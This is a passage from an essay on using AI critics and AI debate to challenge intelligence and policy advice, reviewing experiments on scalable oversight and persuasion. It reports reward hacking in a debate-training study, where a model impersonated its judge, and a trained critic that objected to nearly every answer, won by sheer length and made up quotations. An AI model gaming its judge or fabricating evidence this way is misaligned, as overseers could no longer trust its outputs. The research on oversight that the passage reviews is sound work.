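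Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested the idea on 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers encouraged the seniors to prefer safe choices and the junior to prefer bold ones, and told the junior that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay. The groups discussed which employee to promote and which contractor to hire.

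Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the model (GPT-4o) posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other 12 it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages for it to reword and post. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell a relayed objection from one the model had generated.

The relay made juniors feel worse. Their average answers, on a scale of 1 to 7 except in the last row, were:

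| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Interviews with the participants suggest why. Seniors often ignored the AI, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing if the model had generated the argument itself, but if it was relaying the junior's idea, the junior watched the seniors dismiss it and could not defend it without giving up anonymity. Juniors also had to wait for the model's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. In a position paper that draws on this research, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, lead researcher Lee (2026) concludes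 that protecting people's anonymity does not make others hear them as authentic.

The papers say that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed more characters without sending more messages, and the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Few participants seem to have changed their minds, since about 80 per cent of all final decisions followed the seniors' preference. The experiment also cannot show whether any decision was better, because neither task had a correct answer and the researchers measured only how people felt about the outcome.

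Juniors in the groups that received counterarguments without the relay did feel less marginalised, and one said the machine's dissent made them feel less alone. This supports the older finding that a devil's advocate is most useful to a group that already contains a doubter. But only 12 juniors tried each system, so the results may not hold elsewhere. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports similar comments from 12 groups, but it appears to describe part of the same experiment and so is not independent support.

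Using an AI to relay dissent anonymously might still be worthwhile where open dissent could end a career. But the junior analysts who would need this most are also the people whose evidence most needs to carry their names. Before October 2023, Israeli commanders could have questioned the non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 about her sources. They would have had no reason to look for her if her warning had reached them as one more objection from a machine.

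### Whether a machine's objection counts for less

Charlan Nemeth found that when a person plays devil's advocate, listeners respond by bolstering their own position. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model would avoid this problem, since it does not have to argue against its own beliefs. But the model still objects because someone told it to, and listeners know that.

Labeling an argument as AI-generated does not seem to weaken it much by itself (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the label did not change how persuasive policy messages were, even when readers believed the label.

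*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in all, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. But a reader can distrust a source and still find its argument hard to answer. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, participants who changed their minds mostly said the evidence and logic had persuaded them, and few mentioned the AI's trustworthiness. Those who did not change their minds complained that the evidence was weak, but also that the AI was not trustworthy or objective.

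People seem to care more that a machine is trying to persuade them than that it is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Calling an AI a "devil's advocate" discloses that intent. People may therefore discount an AI critic's objections for the same reason they discount a human's, which is that they know the critic would have objected to any proposal.

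The seniors ignored Lee's system, which shows that groups can dismiss an AI critic, but they might have ignored a person too. Several of Lee's participants, though, thought they would have paid more attention to messages presented as human. None of the three group experiments compared the same objection from a machine, an appointed human and a genuine dissenter. That comparison would add one condition to Nemeth's design, and without it nobody can say whether a machine is a better or worse devil's advocate than a colleague.

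If an organisation hides the fact that an AI wrote an objection, it could make bad arguments more persuasive as well as good ones. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people preferred comments labelled as written by a human, or by a human with AI assistance, and were more easily persuaded by faulty reasoning under those labels. Hiding the source would also mislead a minister about how many people disagree. A minister who thinks an analyst wrote the objection would see the disagreement itself as evidence that somebody who knows the subject expects an attack.

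Repetition caused trouble even when everyone knew where the objections came from. Some of Chiang's participants decided to ignore the critic after it made the same point several times. When it kept asking about facts that were not in the defendant's profile, people made fun of it, and a few became frustrated. Lee's seniors complained instead that the machine's position shifted with the group's. A group would also stop listening to a human advocate who did either, but these faults may be easier to fix in software, and Chiang's critic ran on a model that is now several generations old.

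### What intelligence services have reported

The CIA has described an experiment with AI in a role close to red teaming. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a war game the agency held in April 2025 with In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with it. Six people planned a response to an invented geopolitical crisis. Each had an AI assistant with a fixed disposition, such as a "Pacifist" that preferred the least aggressive course or an "Aggressor" that preferred the most aggressive course.

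These assistants were not devil's advocates, because their dispositions did not depend on what the player thought. Players also chose their own assistants, so one who already wanted to use force could pick the Aggressor and get a detailed list of military options. This is a small-scale version of choosing critics for their answers. In earlier tests, a smaller model often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation whatever role the designers had given it. An AI critic with that tendency might argue only weakly that a neighbour was about to attack.

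The CIA measured the players' opinions but not the quality of their plans. Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so it seems only four players answered. Everyone who answered thought the assistant seemed accurate, but only one player had asked it for its sources and reasoning. Chiang's most accurate groups thought they had done worst, so a good rating from four people is very weak evidence that the assistants helped.

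The agency's wider plans, as officials have described them, use AI more to write assessments than to challenge them. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit them and check them against the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Those checks could include noticing that a paper lacks an alternative analysis, but not necessarily writing one. Israel's military has also used AI to help produce situational assessments during its operations in Iran and Lebanon, ynet reports. If AI models help write the prevailing assessment, an AI critic with the same training may share their mistakes, as Richard Shryock warned of human rivals with the same background.

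### Tasks without a known answer

Researchers prefer tasks with a known answer because they can tell whether a decision was right. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that work on AI devil's advocates has concentrated on such tasks, and tries the technique on designers instead. Strategic judgments rarely have an agreed answer, and without one researchers can easily mistake persuasion for improvement. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), for example, describes an experiment that presents people with AI arguments against their own judgments on moral dilemmas. The researchers prepared arguments for both sides so that every participant would face opposition. If participants on both sides change their minds, the experiment will show that the arguments are persuasive, but not that anyone's judgment improved.

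Like the studies of human advocates, these experiments also differ from government in that participants had little at stake and could trust the facts they were given. False reports may be a particular problem for a model, which could build an excellent argument on one if it had read nothing else.

The experiments were also too short to show whether people eventually stop listening to an AI critic. Chiang's groups judged only eight cases with theirs, and some had already lost patience with it. An analyst might face one several times a day for years, and could come to treat its objections as readers treated the Review Department's papers.

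An intelligence service could study this by choosing at random which of its own papers receive an AI objection. A model could cheaply write the hundreds of objections such a trial needs, which no human review office could do. Analysts would still have to read them, however, and the CIA's players seemed put off by long answers even in a game.

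## AI critics set against an AI adviser

Ministers may soon read advice written partly by an AI system, and they may be unable to check it if the system draws on more material than they have read. One proposed remedy is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers devised it mainly for training AI systems, but it is also a form of organised dissent and shares many of the problems of using human critics.

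### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out rules for a debate between two copies of an AI system in *AI safety via debate*. Both copies answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which copy said the most useful true things. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. Once trained, the system can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

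"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, but Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check how long a passport takes, but could not have compared every destination in the world. The debate leaves out the beaches, the weather in August and Hawaii, because it follows a single line of argument until it reaches a claim the judge can settle. If both sides chose their strongest replies, the result is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

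The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs only one contradiction. If the claim holds, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and his co-authors call this an empirical question, but they show how much a weak judge could do if the debaters played perfectly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

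*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, in idealised debates, a judge can reach the right answer after inspecting very little of the transcript. If this also held in practice, ministers with little time to read could judge debates themselves.

The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and between them chose six pixels to show a third program, the judge, which had to name the digit. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels. Its accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent when the program arguing for a false digit did not have to name that digit in advance.

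In an experiment in "AI safety via debate", two programs argued over what an image showed, and neither could lie about the dots it revealed to the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if no one can reveal the coin. Strategic assessment often has the same problem because no one can reveal an adversary's intentions.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

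One debater may know that the other is wrong but be unable to find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test tells both debaters that the number is not prime. Alice says it is prime anyway, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding it means factoring the number, which neither debater can do in a reasonable time. Bob has to pick a range to dispute, and he loses because he probably picks one that contains no factor.

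In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then choose one claim and say whether his figure is too high or too low. Suppose she makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. That is enough to reject Alice's conclusion, which needs all ten to be true. Alice gains only if she can tell where his figures are wrong, which she can't do here. The debaters then break down the claim she chose in the same way, and continue until a human judges the last step.

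Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an honest Alice can win under these rules, and that an honest Bob can hold off a dishonest Alice using a comparable amount of computing. Three of them found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The guarantee for Alice requires a stable argument, one that small doubts about its parts cannot overturn. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority survives even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. A chain of ten steps, each 90 per cent certain, is much more fragile, because the doubts could add up to certainty that some step is wrong.

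Strategic assessments often have this fragile form. In 1973 Israeli analysts reasoned that Syria would not attack without Egypt, and that Egypt would not attack without better aircraft. An AI critic in Bob's role could have defeated the conclusion that there would be no war by casting moderate doubt on each step, without identifying which one was wrong. But the same method also defeats correct chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting these as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense in training, but it is less clearly safe when rejecting "no attack" means mobilising an army.

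### Two debaters or one adviser

Irving and his co-authors wanted both debaters to be free to give the same answer, so that neither had to lie. Most later experiments assign the sides, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did. That paper also introduced the usual comparison, consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

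Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. With two possible answers to each question, judges were right this often:

| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
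|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser with an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, and less accurate when they made a lone adviser more persuasive. Persuasive skill seems to help judges find the right answer only when an equally skilled opponent can respond.

Much of the benefit may have come from getting hidden facts to the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Where the AI judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate beat the single adviser on all the tasks, but the adviser was easy to beat because it was designed to be wrong half the time. In another test,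 the adviser chose its own answer, which is closer to how people use AI, and judges believed it as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges were fooled less often but also rejected a few more correct answers.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's advice is in much the same position as those judges. An adviser with an assigned answer also resembles Team B, whose mandate was to look only for a more alarming case. The best evidence of such an adviser's effect on people comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true. Two debaters raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser barely changed it, leaving it at 60.0 per cent.

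That average hides two large effects. When people's first answer was wrong and the adviser argued for the right one, 74.7 per cent of them ended up right. When their first answer was right and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3 per cent stayed right. If p is the share of people who start out right, an adviser who always takes the opposite side therefore leaves this share right:

0.493p + 0.747(1 − p)

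This improves accuracy only if fewer than about 60 per cent of first answers are right. If 95 per cent were right, the same rates would reduce accuracy to 51 per cent. The rates would surely change, because people who are right that often are probably answering easier questions, and professional analysts should be harder to mislead than volunteers. Even so, a persuasive AI that always argues the opposite looks dangerous for an intelligence service that is usually right.

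Debate did less harm. Among people who were most confident at the start, 13 per cent of right answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 27 per cent after a single adviser. But debate corrected only a third of these people's wrong answers, so by the same arithmetic it helps them only if less than about 72 per cent of their initial answers are right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser produced no gain. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so part of the improvement may be a recovery from an unusually low start. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a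 drop that could be due to chance.

The weakest AI judges may need a less adversarial method than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. This beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judge but did about three points worse than debate with stronger judges.

### Critics that are free to agree

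A critic can also read an answer first and then decide whether to object. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with a weaker model as judge. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers barely more often.

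Critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just noting that the critic disagreed. Neither condition held in the two pairings that failed, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. More rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good critique may be enough.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) taught a Google model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker AI judge accepted. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Late in training, nearly all its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and they were becoming less accurate. When they also trained a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was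 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key.

The critic earned its reward whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one. Early in training it often conceded that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did, although its standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Before the researchers limited the length of its responses, it won almost every exchange by writing a great deal. With an especially weak judge, it made up quotations. Because the trained critic objected to nearly every answer, its objections were much less informative. A human review office that measured its success by how often it changed the minister's mind would have the same incentive to object.

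### An argument about the reserves

These experiments mostly use questions with known answers, and Kenton and colleagues regard moving to questions without known answers as the most critical open problem. The invented case of the neighbour's autumn exercise suggests how far debate might help.

The minister asks whether to call up 20,000 reservists tonight or wait a week. An AI adviser recommends waiting because the neighbour's army has always gone home after its exercises, a call-up might look like preparation for an attack, and the neighbour could not cross the border river without bridging equipment, which is in a depot 200 kilometres away.

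An AI critic that is free to agree accepts the adviser's first two points but disputes the third, because the latest photograph of the depot is nine days old and the equipment could reach the river in two days. The adviser answers that a message intercepted three days ago places the bridging regiment at the depot. The critic quotes the message, which mentions the regiment's headquarters but not its vehicles. The minister can check the photograph's date and the message's wording in a few minutes, without military knowledge. Nothing recent supports the adviser's claim, so the minister orders a new photograph for the morning and puts off the decision until then.

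Suppose the photograph shows that the equipment has gone. The critic expects an attack, while the adviser suggests that this year's exercise includes a river crossing. Nothing in the file can settle which is right, and the neighbour's leader may not have decided whether to attack. Another hour of debate would mainly show the minister which machine argues better. Asking each for a probability, and for the evidence that would change it, would be more useful. For much the same reason, Irving and his co-authors wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it.

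They also worried that a debate follows a single line of evidence, while many judgments depend on several lines together. The ammunition, the reservists and the missing bridges might together justify a call-up even if none does alone. An opposing critic could explain away each in turn and appear to win the debate. If the neighbour had planted the intercepted message, both machines might have argued over its wording without either questioning whether it was genuine.

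### Adviser and critic with the same blind spots

The critic found the old photograph because it was looking for a weak point. Until the bridges moved, neither machine questioned the idea that the neighbour would behave as it had in other years. If both had learned from the same material that weaker states don't start wars they expect to lose, they might never have debated that assumption.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation r leaves r + (1 − r)/3 of one forecaster's error variance. At 0.77 that is 85 per cent, so the three models are equivalent to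 about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both studies tested models that are no longer the latest, but neither gives a reason to expect the trend to reverse by itself.

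Adding copies of the same critic improves accuracy very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one small model judged 46.3 per cent of cases correctly, and a jury of five copies managed 48.2 per cent. Mixing models from different developers did not make their errors independent when they all had the same instructions. Carro and colleagues had more success with panels of seven that mixed different models and fictional personal backgrounds. Discussion raised those panels' accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent, but it did not help panels made up of seven copies of one model.

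A critic can be useful even when its forecasts correlate with the adviser's, because a model may find a fault in an answer that it would have given itself. In the mathematics experiment, the same model served as solver and critic, and the critic still exposed real gaps in the reasoning. Irving and his co-authors even recommend identical debaters, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other cannot refute. The remaining blind spots are faults that the model does not notice even when told to look for them.

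Assigning the critic a side would not fully solve this problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour, at least on subjective questions. A critic that shares the adviser's assumptions may therefore argue against them weakly, and the minister may take the weak argument as a sign that the advice is sound.

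### When the critic is too persuasive

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI and human persuaders discussed British policy with members of the public. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The gap remained after coaching but disappeared when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from producing more information faster.

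The experiment measured changes of opinion, so it does not show that the AI misled anyone. But an AI critic could win an argument against a human analyst whose assessment is correct, just by answering every point within seconds. A debate between two AI systems is fairer in this respect, which is a good reason to give the analyst an AI assistant when the critic is an AI.

A debate between two equally able debaters can still mislead a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective mysteries and name the culprit. In some debates one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a framing repeated early on. These devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study included only debates in which the device changed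 the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

People may be least protected against false arguments when they most need advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of the answer, AI argued as persuasively for falsehood as for truth. False arguments did relatively worse only against people who were already confident of the truth. The simplest protection is a limit on length, which Khan's and Kenton's teams both used, but a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

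### Whoever writes the instructions

A minister's office that wants a more alarming assessment can now tell a model to make the strongest case that the threat is understated, instead of having to find sympathetic experts. It can also run a neutral critic many times and circulate only the run it likes. If a critic objects to a sound assessment in one run out of ten, and the runs vary independently, 20 runs will produce at least one objection 88 per cent of the time. Anyone who sees only that objection will think an impartial machine found a problem.

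Publishing the critic's instructions would help, as Team B's frank statement about its members helped its first readers. It would not be enough, because the critic in the mathematics experiment was told to be fair but was rewarded for winning. The company that trains a critic controls such rewards, and if it also sells the adviser, it has a stake in the result.

The choices that governments faced with human critics have fairly close equivalents for AI. The rules in the last column follow from the evidence so far, but no government is known to have tested them together.

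| Choice | With human critics | With an AI critic | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A board that distrusted the estimates helped pick Team B | Choice of model, developer and training reward | Someone with no stake in the advice chooses, after testing whether the critic catches the adviser's errors |
| Question | Team B looked for a more alarming case | The written instructions | Ask for errors in either direction, and fix the wording before the advice arrives |
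| Access | Israel's Review Department may see raw intelligence but had two people to read it | The files that the model can open | Give it the adviser's sources, and make it quote passages that a reader can check |
| Reporting line | Shryock sent challenges to analysts; the Review Department also writes to leaders | Who receives the critique | Send it to the analysts first, then send serious unresolved points to the minister with a reply |
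| Selective or constant dissent | The Promoter of the Faith always objected; the Red Cell chose its subjects | Whether the model may agree, and what its training rewards | Let it agree, and do not reward it for winning |
| Record | Secrecy hides how often official critics were right | A log of every run, with probabilities and outcomes | Keep the discarded runs too, and score them all |

### Where the comparison fails

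An AI critic has no career to protect. It does not have to give way on one issue to keep its influence, as George Ball did, and nobody can punish it by leaving it out of the next meeting. Training can also discourage dissent, though, because models that learn from people's approval tend to flatter them. And since the critic risks nothing by objecting, its willingness to object is weaker evidence of a strong case than a cautious official's would be.

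A service can also rerun an AI critic with one thing changed. For example, the critic could assess a file like the one on Cyprus in July 1974 with and without the untested source's report. If the two assessments differed greatly, the analysts would know that the conclusion depended heavily on one person. Human critics can't do this properly because they can't forget the report once they have read it.

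The most useful difference may be that a service can test an AI critic on old files before relying on it. The files should include many assessments that turned out to be right, so that the test also counts false alarms. A human office would need decades to build such a record. The model must not know how the cases ended, which rules out famous ones such as October 1973. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* set aside 154 of its 568 questions for a cleaner comparison, because the models might already have seen the answers. Intelligence services have an advantage, since many of their files have never been public.

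Such a test would measure false alarms more precisely than successes. Suppose a service tries a critic on 200 old assessments, ten of which were seriously wrong, and the critic objects to five of the ten and to 19 of the 190 sound ones. Its true rate of false alarms is probably between 6 and 15 per cent, but its true rate of catching errors could be from about 19 to 81 per cent. The service would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, though that might take days instead of decades.
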